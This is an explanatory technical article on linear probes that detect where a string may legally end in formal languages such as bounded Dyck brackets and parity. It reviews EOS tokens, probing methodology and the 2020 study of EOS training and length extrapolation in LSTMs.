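# Linear probes for where a sequence may legally end, and what their accuracy shows about learned termination

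## Formal languages, end-of-sequence tokens and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. In a language model, a probe can look for information about whether the text so far would be complete if it stopped there. Readers disagree about which English fragments are finished sentences, so much of the careful work uses artificial languages with rules that define exactly which strings are complete.

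### Strings, prefixes and brackets

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty string, which has no symbols. A formal language is any set of strings. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) give three examples over the alphabet {a, b, c}: the set {a, b, ab, ba}, the set of all strings that begin with a, and the set of all strings of even length.

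A prefix is the part of a string read so far. A prefix that belongs to the language is a complete string, so the string may legally end there. In the even-length language, every second prefix is complete. The may-end label is 1 at each position where the prefix is a complete string and 0 elsewhere. A string can continue past a position labelled 1.

Much of the work on endings uses brackets. Dyck-k is the language of strings built from k types of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of its own type and pairs never cross. The depth of a prefix is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) limits the depth to at most m, which gives Dyck-(k,m). The stack state is the ordered list of brackets opened and not yet closed. Each opening bracket is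 added to the end of the list, and each closing bracket removes the last entry.

The string `([])[]` belongs to Dyck-(2,2). Token by token it runs as follows.

| Position | Token | Stack state | Depth | What may come next | May-end label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `)` | 0 |
| 2 | `[` | `([` | 2 | `]` only | 0 |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `)` | 0 |
| 4 | `)` | empty | 0 | `(` or `[` or the end | 1 |
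| 5 | `[` | `[` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `]` | 0 |
| 6 | `]` | empty | 0 | `(` or `[` or the end | 1 |

The token `]` appears at positions 3 and 6 with different labels, so the latest token alone does not determine whether the string may end. That depends on whether the stack is empty. The string could have ended at position 4, but it continued.

The limit m matters because it makes the memory finite. Dyck-(2,2) has only seven stack states: the empty one, two with a single bracket and four with two brackets. Without a limit, the stack can outgrow any network of fixed size and precision. Hewitt and colleagues chose the bounded version partly because human sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep. They also proved that an LSTM, a type of recurrent network described below, needs no more than 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m hidden units to generate Dyck-(k,m), which comes to four for the language in the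 table. The proof doesn't establish whether training finds such a solution, which has to be tested empirically.

### Next-token probabilities and the EOS token

A language model is a probability distribution over strings. Most models build it one token at a time, a token being the unit of text the model reads (here, one bracket). Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and multiplying these along the string gives a probability for the whole. The product needs one more factor. Without it, the result is the probability of every string that begins this way, long or short. Designers therefore add a special end-of-sequence symbol, the EOS token, which a model emits to stop:

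p(y₁…y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁…y_{T−1}) × p(EOS | y₁…y_T)

The simplest case in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* has an alphabet with one letter, a, and gives a string of n letters the probability 2^−(n+1). At each step, the next token is either another a or EOS, each with probability 1/2. The string aa therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Without the EOS factor, the product is 1/4, which is the combined probability of aa and all longer strings.

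Having an EOS token does not guarantee that a model stops. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, constructed a recurrent network whose EOS probability at step t is 1/(e^t + 1). That probability is always above zero, but it shrinks so fast that all finite strings together receive only about 0.702 of the total probability, and the rest falls on sequences that never end. They also proved that transformer language models terminate with probability 1, but the proof does not establish where they stop. In another of their examples, the EOS probability is 0.1 at every second step and zero at the others, so the model is certain to stop but can do so only after an odd number of tokens.

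Hewitt and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some threshold ε above zero, the language contains exactly the strings in which every token, including EOS, receives probability at least ε. Such a model gives EOS a probability of at least ε after every complete string and less than ε after any other legal prefix. One could therefore recover the may-end label by comparing the model's EOS probability with ε.

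A model can also be trained without an EOS token. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) write in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that standard presentations of hidden Markov models, an older family of sequence models, left EOS out, and that researchers in language processing began to insist on it only in the late 1990s. They call a model +EOS if each of its training strings ends with an EOS token, and -EOS if none does. A -EOS model has no stopping probability to inspect, so any information it carries about legal endings would have to be found in its internal representations.

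### Hidden states and the linear probe

Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out, a network computes lists of numbers. The hidden state is the vector of activations it holds after reading a token. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries two vectors forward, a cell c and an output h:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

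Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and c̃_t is candidate new content. The gates f, i and o hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous h. They set, respectively, how much of the old cell is kept, how much new content is added, and how much of the result passes into h_t. Everything the network retains about the prefix must be stored in c_t and h_t. Researchers usually call h_t the hidden state, because the next-token probabilities come from it. The network multiplies h_t by a matrix V and adds a constant to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

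A transformer has no running summary of this kind. Each layer computes a vector for every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones in the layer below. Each token therefore has one hidden state per layer, and a study has to specify which layer it used.

The probe itself is short:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the may-end label is 1. The researcher runs the model over many strings, stores the hidden state at each position with its label, and adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to the labels. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training the probe cannot change the hidden states. Since p exceeds one half exactly when w·h + b is positive, a perfect probe means that a flat boundary separates the hidden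 states at positions where the string may end from those at positions where it may not.

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used the many-class form, softmax(Wh + b), which reduces to the formula above when there are two classes. They looked at linear readouts because processing can't add information about the input, but can make it easier to read out linearly. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the probe's error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Similarly, a raw string of brackets already contains the answer. A sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the nesting for itself, so its success would reveal little about the model, whereas a linear probe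 can do almost none of that work.

The model computes its EOS score the same way, by multiplying the last hidden state by one row of V and adding a constant. A may-end probe on that state amounts to an extra output unit with a different training target.

### Probing sentence vectors

Language researchers adopted the method to examine sentence vectors, which are single lists of numbers that represent whole sentences. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested whether a sentence vector preserves who did what to whom. In their leading example, a classifier must identify the sentences in which a professor does the recommending. Detecting the words "professor" and "recommend" is not enough, because the counterexamples contain both words with the professor in another role ("the student recommended the professor").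 The sentences also include passives and relative clauses, so word order does not reveal the answer.

Their pilot used logistic regression, the linear probe defined above. For every type of vector they tried, the probe detected with 100% accuracy whether the word "school" occurred. When tested on whether the school was the one acting, it scored 48% and 49%, no better than guessing, on two types that average word vectors. It scored 91% on vectors from Skip-Thought, a recurrent network. Averaging destroys word order, so this pattern was expected, and they offered it as a proof of concept. They also pointed out that a crude rule about word order might be enough for sentences this simple.

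The 2018 follow-up by Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, used tighter controls. Earlier work by other researchers had found that averaged word vectors reached 70% on a word-order task, which should have been impossible without some regularity in the data. So the team used a program to generate sentences with known meanings, and held out certain noun-verb pairs for the test. They also required averaged vectors to score at chance on any task that depends on order. One task was to decide whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb, and another was to decide whether a given verb was negated. On negation, three of the four sequence models scored between 96% and 99%. On agency, no model scored above 64%, and InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 50%.

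The high negation scores are less impressive than they look. The authors suspected that the models had merely linked each negation to the next verb, a shortcut that works on these sentences and falls well short of representing what negation applies to. Accuracy established that the label was recoverable without establishing what the vector encoded. (The classifier here had one hidden layer. The word in question varied from item to item, and a linear formula can only add up the evidence from word and sentence separately; it cannot look one up in the other.)

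Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks to test which properties of a sentence are preserved in vectors from different networks and training methods. Two tasks cover surface properties, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains. Three cover syntax, including the depth of the parse tree and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The other five include identifying the tense of the main verb and detecting a noun or verb that does not belong. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and equal numbers in every class, so always guessing one answer would do no better than chance.

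The team removed cues task by task. Deep parse trees tend to belong to long sentences, so it sampled sentences to break that link, and a classifier given only the length then scored 18.1% on tree depth, against 17.9% for a constant guess. For tense, the verbs in the test set never appeared as targets in training. Averaged word vectors still reached 89.1%, because the other verbs in the sentence remained a cue. In 95.2% of test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of them.

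Conneau and colleagues concluded that trained encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties, well beyond what simple baselines do. But a recurrent encoder with random weights scored 73.3% at spotting the intruding word and 89.2% on tense, about the same as the 73.2% and 89.5% that the same architecture scored after training on English-French translation. For these properties, the architecture and its pretrained word vectors accounted for nearly all of the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy was poor evidence of anything learned in training. The main results came from classifiers with a hidden layer, but logistic regression came close on most tasks. For the translation-trained encoder, the largest gap was on tree depth, where the hidden-layer classifier scored 51.7% and logistic regression scored 45.7%.

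Later surveys draw more cautious conclusions from such scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019 and warn that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear readability has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, property and dataset are specified. In one example they cite, a model of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%.

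For bracket languages, a few lines of code can compute every label exactly, which avoids parser errors. But it is still unclear whether a probe that finds legal endings shows that the model has learned when to stop. The probe may identify every legal ending from the hidden states of a -EOS model, which has no end-of-sequence token to stop with. Even a +EOS model may not use the information that a probe can decode.

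## The 2020 experiment on bracket sequences

Newman and colleagues used probes as part of a study of why language models do badly on strings longer than any in their training data. They suspected the EOS token. A model can fail on a long string by producing the wrong content or by stopping in the wrong place. Earlier researchers had separated the two failures at test time by forcing a trained model to continue to the correct length. Newman and colleagues also removed the stopping decision from training, and compared the resulting -EOS models with ordinary +EOS models. They tested the models first on bracket sequences, then on a synthetic command-following task and German-English translation, but reported a may-end probe only for the brackets.

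### Generating the strings

Dyck-(k,m) is only a set of strings, so anyone who wants training data from it needs a rule for drawing samples. Newman and colleagues used two types of bracket, set the depth limit m to 4, 6 or 8, and built each string token by token:

- If the stack is empty, end the string with probability 1/2 or open a bracket with probability 1/2.
- If between 1 and m − 1 brackets are open, open another or close the most recent one, each with probability 1/2.
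- If m brackets are open, close the most recent one.

A new opening bracket is equally likely to be of either type. The depth therefore follows a random walk between 0 and m.

This rule rarely produces long strings, because a string has an even chance of ending each time the stack empties. Short strings would be too easy, since a network could close the last few brackets just by storing the first few. Newman and colleagues therefore kept only strings with lengths between 6m(m − 2) + 40 and 7m(m − 2) + 60. They chose the minimum so that a string would, on average, go from an empty stack to a full one and back at least three times.

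The quadratic form comes from the random walk, which needs about m² steps to climb from 0 to m and about m² more to return. Three round trips take about 6m² tokens, or 96, 216 and 384 for the three depth limits. These are slightly above the minimum lengths and within the training ranges.

| Depth limit m | Hidden units | Training strings | Training lengths | Test lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10,000 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 |
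| 6 | 30 | 100,000 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 |
| 8 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 |

Each model was a single-layer LSTM with 5m hidden units, two and a half times the 2m that Hewitt and colleagues had proved sufficient for two types of bracket. Training used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, 32 or 64 strings, depending on m. The 10,000 test strings for each language were about ten times as long as the training strings. Below, "in-domain" refers to lengths within the training range and "out-of-domain" to longer ones.

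The deepest language in the table also has the largest network, the longest strings and a hundred times as many examples as the shallowest. A trend from m = 4 to m = 8 could come from any of these differences, so the informative comparisons are between +EOS and -EOS models in the same row.

### What each model sees of endings

The minimum length makes the contrast between +EOS and -EOS training less simple than it sounds.

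The training strings for the +EOS model with m = 4 return to the empty stack several times before the 88th token, and each prefix that ends at such a point is itself a complete string. None of these prefixes has an EOS token after it, because every training string runs to at least 88 tokens. The training data therefore has no example of a short string such as `()` ending. If the model fits this data perfectly, it gives EOS a probability of almost zero after `()`. By the threshold definition of Hewitt and colleagues, it would then generate only the strings of 88 to 116 tokens, a small part of Dyck-(2,4).

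The EOS target in training therefore differs from the may-end label for most positions labelled 1. To predict EOS well, a +EOS model has to combine whether the stack is empty with how far along the string it is, while the may-end label depends only on whether the stack is empty. A -EOS model's training includes no endings, so nothing in it marks any position as a place to stop.

### Closing brackets at ten times the length

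The main test was whether a model kept track of which bracket to close. The sampling rule picks opening brackets at random, so they can't be predicted, but the stack determines the type of any closing bracket. At each position where a closing bracket was legal, Newman and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the two closing brackets. They counted a success if the correct one had more than 80% of the sum. For example, if the two together had a probability of 20%, the correct one needed more than 16%.

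Most matching brackets are close together, so a plain average would mainly measure short-range memory. They computed the success rate separately for each distance between an opening bracket and its partner, then averaged the rates, so that rare long-distance pairs counted as much as common short ones. The score has no single chance level, because a model that splits the probability evenly between types scores 0, while one that puts nearly all of it on one type at random scores about 0.5.

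Every model reached a perfect score on in-domain validation strings, as the design required. The out-of-domain scores below are medians of five training runs. The last column shows results for a variant of the -EOS models, explained later.

| Depth limit m | +EOS | -EOS | -EOS with random cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The +EOS models lost much of their ability to match brackets because something had gone wrong with their memory of the stack. Premature stopping can't explain the loss, since the metric compares the probabilities of closing brackets only with each other, and any probability the model wrongly assigns to EOS doesn't affect the score.

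The perplexity results agree. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has left for the next token, so lower is better. The sampling rule sets the lowest achievable perplexity. When some brackets are open but fewer than m, the next token carries 1.5 bits of uncertainty. It carries one bit when the stack is empty and the string must continue, and none when the stack is full. Averaged over a long random walk, this comes to 1.5 − 1/m bits, or perplexities of 2.38, 2.52 and 2.59 for the three languages. The -EOS models scored exactly these values in-domain, and the +EOS models were within 0.01 of them, so both kinds of model had learned the in-domain distribution about as well as possible.

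Out of domain, the -EOS models rose only to 2.93, 2.60 and 2.68, whereas the +EOS models rose to 7.09, 5.14 and 5.24. A model that gave equal probability to all five tokens (four brackets and EOS) would score 5, so the +EOS models did worse than uniform guessing. Some of that excess may come from probability assigned to EOS where the test strings continued, so the bracket-closing score is the cleaner measure.

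The -EOS models were not perfect either, and Newman and colleagues suspected that the training data still revealed information about length. Every training string ends with an empty stack, so its last token is always a closing bracket, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones near the maximum length. A -EOS model can use this pattern by tracking its position, even with no EOS token to predict. To remove the pattern, they cut a random number of tokens off the end of each training string. The retrained models scored 1.0 on bracket closing for all three depth limits.

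This random-cutoff result is probably the best causal evidence in the experiment, because changing one feature of the data removes the remaining errors. It also suggests that any incentive to track position causes harm, and that the EOS token is just the strongest such incentive.

Hewitt and colleagues' earlier experiment complicates the case against EOS. Their LSTMs trained on strings with an end symbol and still closed brackets almost perfectly, with an error below 0.0001 after 20 million tokens of training. But they tested only up to twice the maximum training length, and their training data included short strings. A string could end at an early return to the empty stack, so position was a much weaker guide to stopping. The two studies differ in both test length and the inclusion of short training strings, and neither varied the minimum length on its own. A +EOS model trained on strings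 of all lengths might have extrapolated much better than the ones in the table.

### Clusters and length manifolds

To see what had gone wrong inside the +EOS models, Newman and colleagues plotted the models' hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For Dyck-(2,4), the first two directions captured 67.5% of the variance in the +EOS model's 20-dimensional hidden states and 62.3% in the -EOS model's.

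In both models, the hidden states formed clusters that corresponded to stack states, of which Dyck-(2,4) has 31. The first component roughly indicated which type of bracket was on top of the stack. As a model read a string, its hidden state moved from one cluster to another. The hidden states for an empty stack, where the string may end, all fell in one cluster at the bottom of the plot.

The +EOS clusters were also elongated. Hidden states from early in a string lay on one side of each cluster and states from late in the string on the other, so the plot showed position as well as stack state. Newman and colleagues called these clusters length manifolds. None were visible for the -EOS model on in-domain strings, though some appeared on the longer strings.

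On out-of-domain strings, the +EOS hidden states ran past the ends of the clusters from training. Many piled up at the tips, and others left the familiar region entirely. Newman and colleagues offered a two-part explanation:

1. A +EOS model tracks position because it has to know when an EOS token is due.
2. The network's rule for moving from one hidden state to the next breaks down near the edges of the region it visited in training.

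Both parts were hypotheses. The plots omit about a third of the variance, and nobody tested whether moving a hidden state along a length manifold changed the model's predictions.

Later work on other recurrent models supports the second part. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that such models fail on long inputs when they reach states that never arose in training. In a small Mamba-2 model, a recurrent language model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

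They then changed the states used in training. In one treatment, each training sequence started from the final state of a different sequence instead of from zeros. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, treatments of this kind extended good performance from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000, so direct training on longer sequences wasn't always necessary. This is stronger evidence than a plot because changing the range of states fixed the failure. It doesn't show that EOS plays a part, however, since these models failed at ordinary text prediction. Short training strings don't always lead to such failures either, since the -EOS bracket models were trained on the same lengths as the +EOS models and mostly avoided failure.

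The closest test of the first part is in Dräger (2026), *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*. Small recurrent networks learned to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times, as instructed, and then emit EOS. Their hidden states encoded the number of steps left. With two copies left, a network's hidden state was nearly the same whether the instruction was for three copies or four. Dräger altered the hidden state at the boundary between copies to resemble that of a run with one fewer copy remaining. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network then produced the whole shortened output correctly and emitted EOS one copy early.

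A recurrent network trained with EOS can keep a countdown and use it to stop. A countdown is the right solution in the copying task because the correct ending depends on a count. A bracket string, however, may end at any length whenever the stack is empty, so position was useful in that task only because the training lengths were restricted.

*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, states the counter explanation more firmly than the evidence warrants, attributing the bracket result to an implicit counter that the EOS token introduces. Newman and colleagues showed that training with EOS hurts extrapolation in this setup and that position is visible in the hidden states of models trained this way.

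### The may-end probe

In the plots, a straight line could separate the empty-stack cluster from the others. A line in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary in the full space of hidden states, so there was good reason to expect a linear probe to work. Newman and colleagues trained one to make a may-end decision after every token, and reported these accuracies, again as medians of five runs:

| Depth limit m | +EOS, in-domain | -EOS, in-domain | +EOS, out-of-domain | -EOS, out-of-domain |
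|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

Bracket prediction helps explain why the -EOS models have perfect in-domain scores even though their training never included the end of a string. The empty stack is the only stack state after which no closing bracket can follow, so a -EOS model has to recognise it to predict the next bracket well, whether or not a string may end there.

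An LSTM this size can also easily support a linear readout. In the network that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, the score for the end symbol is a positive constant plus a weighted sum over the stack slots, and any occupied slot makes the total negative. They left the question of whether a string can end out of their evaluation because they considered it too easy. Counting open brackets is enough to answer it, and earlier work had found that LSTMs learn to count.

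This helps explain a discrepancy in the +EOS results. At m = 8, these models scored only 0.68 on bracket closing out-of-domain, yet the probe reached 0.97 on their hidden states. A model can fail to track which brackets are open and still represent that some are. However, the comparison favors the probe because the may-end label is 0 at most positions, so always predicting 0 would also score well.

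The probe can also have high accuracy per token and still make many errors in each string. The test strings for m = 8 average about 3,600 tokens, so an accuracy of 0.97 means around 110 wrong decisions per string. At m = 4, an accuracy of 0.90 means about 100 in a string of 1,000 tokens. Even a score of 1.0 could be rounded up from 0.995, which would allow up to about 18 errors per string at m = 8. Anyone who used the probe to end strings would get an illegal ending the first time it wrongly answered 1.

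At out-of-domain lengths, the probe did better on -EOS models than on +EOS models for all three depth limits. Newman and colleagues linked this to the disordered hidden states in their plots. But the gaps are only 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and the researchers reported medians without any measure of spread between runs. The bracket-closing scores are much stronger evidence that EOS training harmed the models.

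Newman and colleagues concluded from the probe only that, even in a -EOS model, a linear separator exists between the hidden states where the string may end and those where it may not. This mattered in practice because a -EOS model extrapolates better but cannot stop, so it is unusable by itself. A separate classifier might decide when to stop without the side effects of EOS training. They saw no such simple solution in their other two tasks. As an alternative, they suggested penalising a +EOS model during training for hidden states that reveal the token's position.

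They also noted that the +EOS models had received no signal that a string could end at earlier points where the stack was empty, so this had to be taught through a probe. On that account, the rule for stopping comes from the probe's labels. The language model supplies hidden states in which the rule is easy to express, which is less than having learned when to stop.

Newman and colleagues left out several details needed to judge the accuracies. They did not report the base rate (the share of positions labeled 1) or divide the errors into false alarms and missed endings, which would have very different effects on a system that used the probe to stop. They also ran no controls, such as a probe on an untrained LSTM or a classifier given only the latest token and its position. The first control matters because Conneau and colleagues found that random encoders matched trained ones on some properties.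 Newman and colleagues also reported no probe scores for the random-cutoff models, which extrapolated best.

The paper also gives almost no detail about how the probe was trained. It omits the loss function, the regularisation, the number of training positions and which strings those positions came from. Without that last detail, the out-of-domain scores are ambiguous. If Newman and colleagues trained the probe on short strings and applied it unchanged to long ones, a score of 1.0 means that the same boundary still separates the empty-stack states from the rest when strings are ten times longer. If they trained a new probe on the long strings, the score means only that some flat boundary separates them there, possibly a different one.

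## Choosing the label and the language

How informative a stopping probe is depends on the label it predicts and the language its strings come from. Bracket languages tie the label to bracket prediction, as in the 2020 experiment. Other languages avoid this problem, but some are hard for certain kinds of network to learn.

### Three meanings of "the end"

A classifier for endings could have any of three targets:

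- whether the prefix may end, which is a fact about the language and is what the may-end label records
- whether the task is finished, which depends on the output so far and on the instruction it answers
- whether the model will stop, which depends on the probability the model gives to EOS and on how a program picks tokens from its probabilities

An output can be a complete string before the task is finished. Newman and colleagues tested command following with SCAN, a dataset in which a model translates simple commands into robot actions. The correct output for "walk left twice" is TURN_LEFT WALK TURN_LEFT WALK. The first two actions are already a complete string, because they correctly answer the shorter command "walk left", but they finish only half of this task. A model might stop there, or continue past the fourth action.

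Bracket strings have no instruction, so there is no task to finish. Each time the stack empties, the sampling rule randomly decides whether the string ends. Labels based on where each sampled string ended would put a 0 at position 4 of `([])[]` and a 1 at position 6, although the stack is empty at both positions and the prefix gives no information about whether the string will end there. A probe trained on these labels could only guess or learn to use position as a cue.

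The may-end label requires neither an instruction nor a model that can stop, so it applies equally to +EOS and -EOS models and is the natural choice for comparing them.

### Computing the label

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each symbol. Some of its states are accepting, and a string belongs to the language if the automaton is in one of them after the last symbol. To label a string, a researcher runs the automaton on it and labels a symbol 1 if reading it leaves the automaton in an accepting state.

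For Dyck-(k,m), Hewitt and colleagues use the stack states as the states of the automaton. Legal brackets move the automaton between stack states, EOS moves it from the empty stack to an accepting state, and any illegal symbol moves it to a reject state that it cannot leave. Dyck-(2,2) therefore needs nine states, the seven stack states plus the accepting and reject states. Here the may-end label is 1 wherever EOS would lead to the accepting state. If depth is unlimited, a parser with a growing stack replaces the automaton, and for a single type of bracket a counter is enough.

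The researcher also has to decide which language the labels refer to, because a finite training set always fits several. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) points out that a language model trained on samples of one-type brackets with unlimited depth may instead learn the version with a depth limit, since the samples have a maximum depth. That ambiguity doesn't affect the labels here because a string is complete at an empty stack in both versions. A length restriction matters more, because with a minimum length like those in the 2020 experiment, early returns to the empty stack would be labeled 0 instead of 1.

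An invalid prefix such as `(]` is labeled 0, as an unfinished prefix is, but no continuation can make it valid. This problem doesn't arise when positions are taken from valid strings, but it can in text generated by the model. A study that probes generated text should therefore count positions after the first illegal symbol separately.

### Training a network on legal continuations

Researchers were training networks directly on this label long before the 2020 study, usually as part of a larger target. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) traces the approach to work by Jeffrey Elman (1991) and by Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2001). The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts every symbol that could legally come next, including an end symbol. It has one output unit per symbol, each with its own sigmoid, so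 several can be on at once. An output above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the symbol is legal, and a string counts as correct only if every output is right at every position.

One of their languages is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For `aabb`, the targets after each symbol are "a or b", "a or b", "b" and "end", so the unit for the end symbol is trained on exactly the may-end label. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) define the task formally in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. After a valid prefix w, the model must output the set of symbols σ for which some string in the language begins with wσ.

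A network can be given the full may-end label in training without being told that strings end. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, left the end symbol out of their bracket experiments and trained networks to predict only which brackets could come next. They summarised each target as a number, in which `)` adds 1 if it is legal next, `]` adds 2 if it is, and opening brackets add nothing because they are always legal. For `(())()()`, the targets are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The zeros, at positions 4, 6 and 8, mark exactly where the string may end, so these targets are the may-end label with 0 and 1 swapped.

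LSTMs learned this task almost perfectly for one type of bracket. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, networks with three hidden units got every test string of 52 to 100 symbols right in nine of ten runs, and 99.98% in the tenth. With two types and no depth limit, the median LSTM got 31% of the short test strings right and 0.2% of the long ones. But the all-or-nothing score does not show which part of the target the networks got wrong. Choosing between `)` and `]` requires a stack, while a counter is enough to detect an empty stack, so these networks may have predicted the may-end part much better than these scores suggest. To study endings with this task, it would be better to score each output unit separately.

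Bhattamishra and colleagues prefer legal-symbol prediction to language modelling because it gives the network the rules explicitly. A language model receives one next token at a time and has to infer from many examples that a token never occurs in a given context. For a study of learned termination, the explicit rules are a reason to choose language modelling instead. If the target at every position includes whether the end symbol is legal, training has already taught the network the label, and a probe would only reproduce one of the network's output units.

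### Complete strings and closing brackets

The zeros in the table of targets were no accident. Call a symbol legal after a prefix if adding it gives a prefix of some string in the language. Then, for any valid prefix w of a Dyck language, with or without a depth limit:

w is complete exactly when no closing bracket is legal after w.

If w is complete, every opening bracket in w is already matched, so the stack is empty. Another closing bracket would have nothing to match, and no later symbols could repair the string, so no closing bracket is legal.

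Suppose w is valid but incomplete. Its stack cannot be empty, because a valid prefix with an empty stack is well nested and therefore complete. Adding the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack lowers the depth by one, so it cannot break the limit m. Closing the remaining brackets from the top down then produces a complete string, so the added bracket was legal. Hewitt and colleagues use the same procedure in their proof to show that every valid prefix begins some complete string.

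In a bracket language, then, "the string may end here" and "no closing bracket can come next" are the same label. A -EOS model that could not tell these positions from others would predict brackets measurably worse. If a model for m = 4 treated an empty stack as if it held a single `(`, it would give half its probability to `)`, which cannot occur there, and its loss would rise by one bit at each empty stack. Under the sampling rule, the stack is empty at about one position in eight, so the perplexity would rise from 2.38 to about 2.59. The -EOS models scored 2.38 on strings of the training lengths, so they cannot have been making an error of this size.

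A probe can succeed on such a model even if the model has learned nothing about endings. The probe may have found the information the model uses to rule out closing brackets, which coincides with the may-end label.

Allowing the brackets to cross doesn't help, because a string is still complete exactly when no closing bracket is legal. Suzgun and colleagues also tested "shuffle" languages, in which each type of bracket must balance separately, so `([)]` is legal. After `([`, both closing brackets are legal in the shuffle language, while only `]` is legal in Dyck-2. The same proof applies to shuffle languages, with a counter for each bracket type in place of the stack.

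### Languages in which every symbol stays legal

A different example is the language of strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's, which researchers usually write with 0s and 1s and call Parity. Both a and b are legal after every prefix, because one more a can always make an odd count even, so prefixes differ only in whether the string may stop there. For example, `ab` is incomplete and `abba` is complete, but either can be followed by a or b.

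Suppose a fair coin picks each symbol and a string can end only after an even number of a's. For a -EOS model, the best prediction is one half for each letter at every position, which gives a perplexity of exactly 2. The model can achieve this without storing anything about the prefix. A +EOS model has to give EOS some probability after an even number of a's and almost none after an odd number, so it has to track whether the number is even or odd. If a probe predicts the may-end label much more accurately from the +EOS model, training on endings is the likely cause. The -EOS model's probe may still beat guessing, because a network's hidden states can carry information about the prefix even if training never taught it to keep that information.

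The choice of strings can spoil this comparison. Suppose that each string stops with probability 1/2 at every even count, and that the researcher discards the short ones, as Newman and colleagues did with brackets. A string is more likely to be kept if its early counts are mostly odd, because it cannot stop at an odd count. Among the remaining strings, the next symbol is *a* two-thirds of the time after an even count and one-third of the time after an odd count, until close to the minimum length. Tracking the count now helps a -EOS model predict the next symbol. A fixed maximum length creates a similar bias near the end.

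A better method is to draw a minimum length for each string first, then toss the coin for each symbol and stop at the first even count once the string has reached that length. The decision to stop never depends on later tosses, so the coin stays fair at every position where another symbol follows. The minimum lengths should start at zero, so that a +EOS model is also trained on the ends of short strings.

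A -EOS model has little need to track completeness in the language aⁿbⁿ either. After the first b, every remaining symbol is a b, so the model can predict each one perfectly without counting. Each string is complete only at its last symbol, where it must also end, so a probe gets one positive example per string and can't separate "may end" from "must end".

Some languages are useless for this purpose because every valid prefix is already complete. One example is the set of strings over {0, 1} that never contain three 0s in a row, where the label is always 1.

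### Matching the language to the network

The even-count language suits recurrent networks such as LSTMs but not transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both to predict legal symbols, including EOS, on strings of up to 50 symbols. In this language, only the legality of EOS changes from position to position, so their score measures the share of strings on which a network gets every may-end label right. LSTMs scored 100% at the training lengths and on longer strings of up to 100 symbols. Transformers with position information scored 68.7% at the training lengths and 0% on the longer strings.

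Mamba and similar recurrent models, known as state space models, have a related limitation. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no finite-precision state space model with non-negative gates can recognise the language at every length. In their proof, the input repeats the counted symbol (a, in the version above). As the string grows, the model's activations settle towards a fixed value and stop distinguishing odd counts from even ones. If a probe fails on a +EOS transformer or Mamba model, this difficulty with counting may be the cause, and the failure would be weak evidence about EOS training in general.

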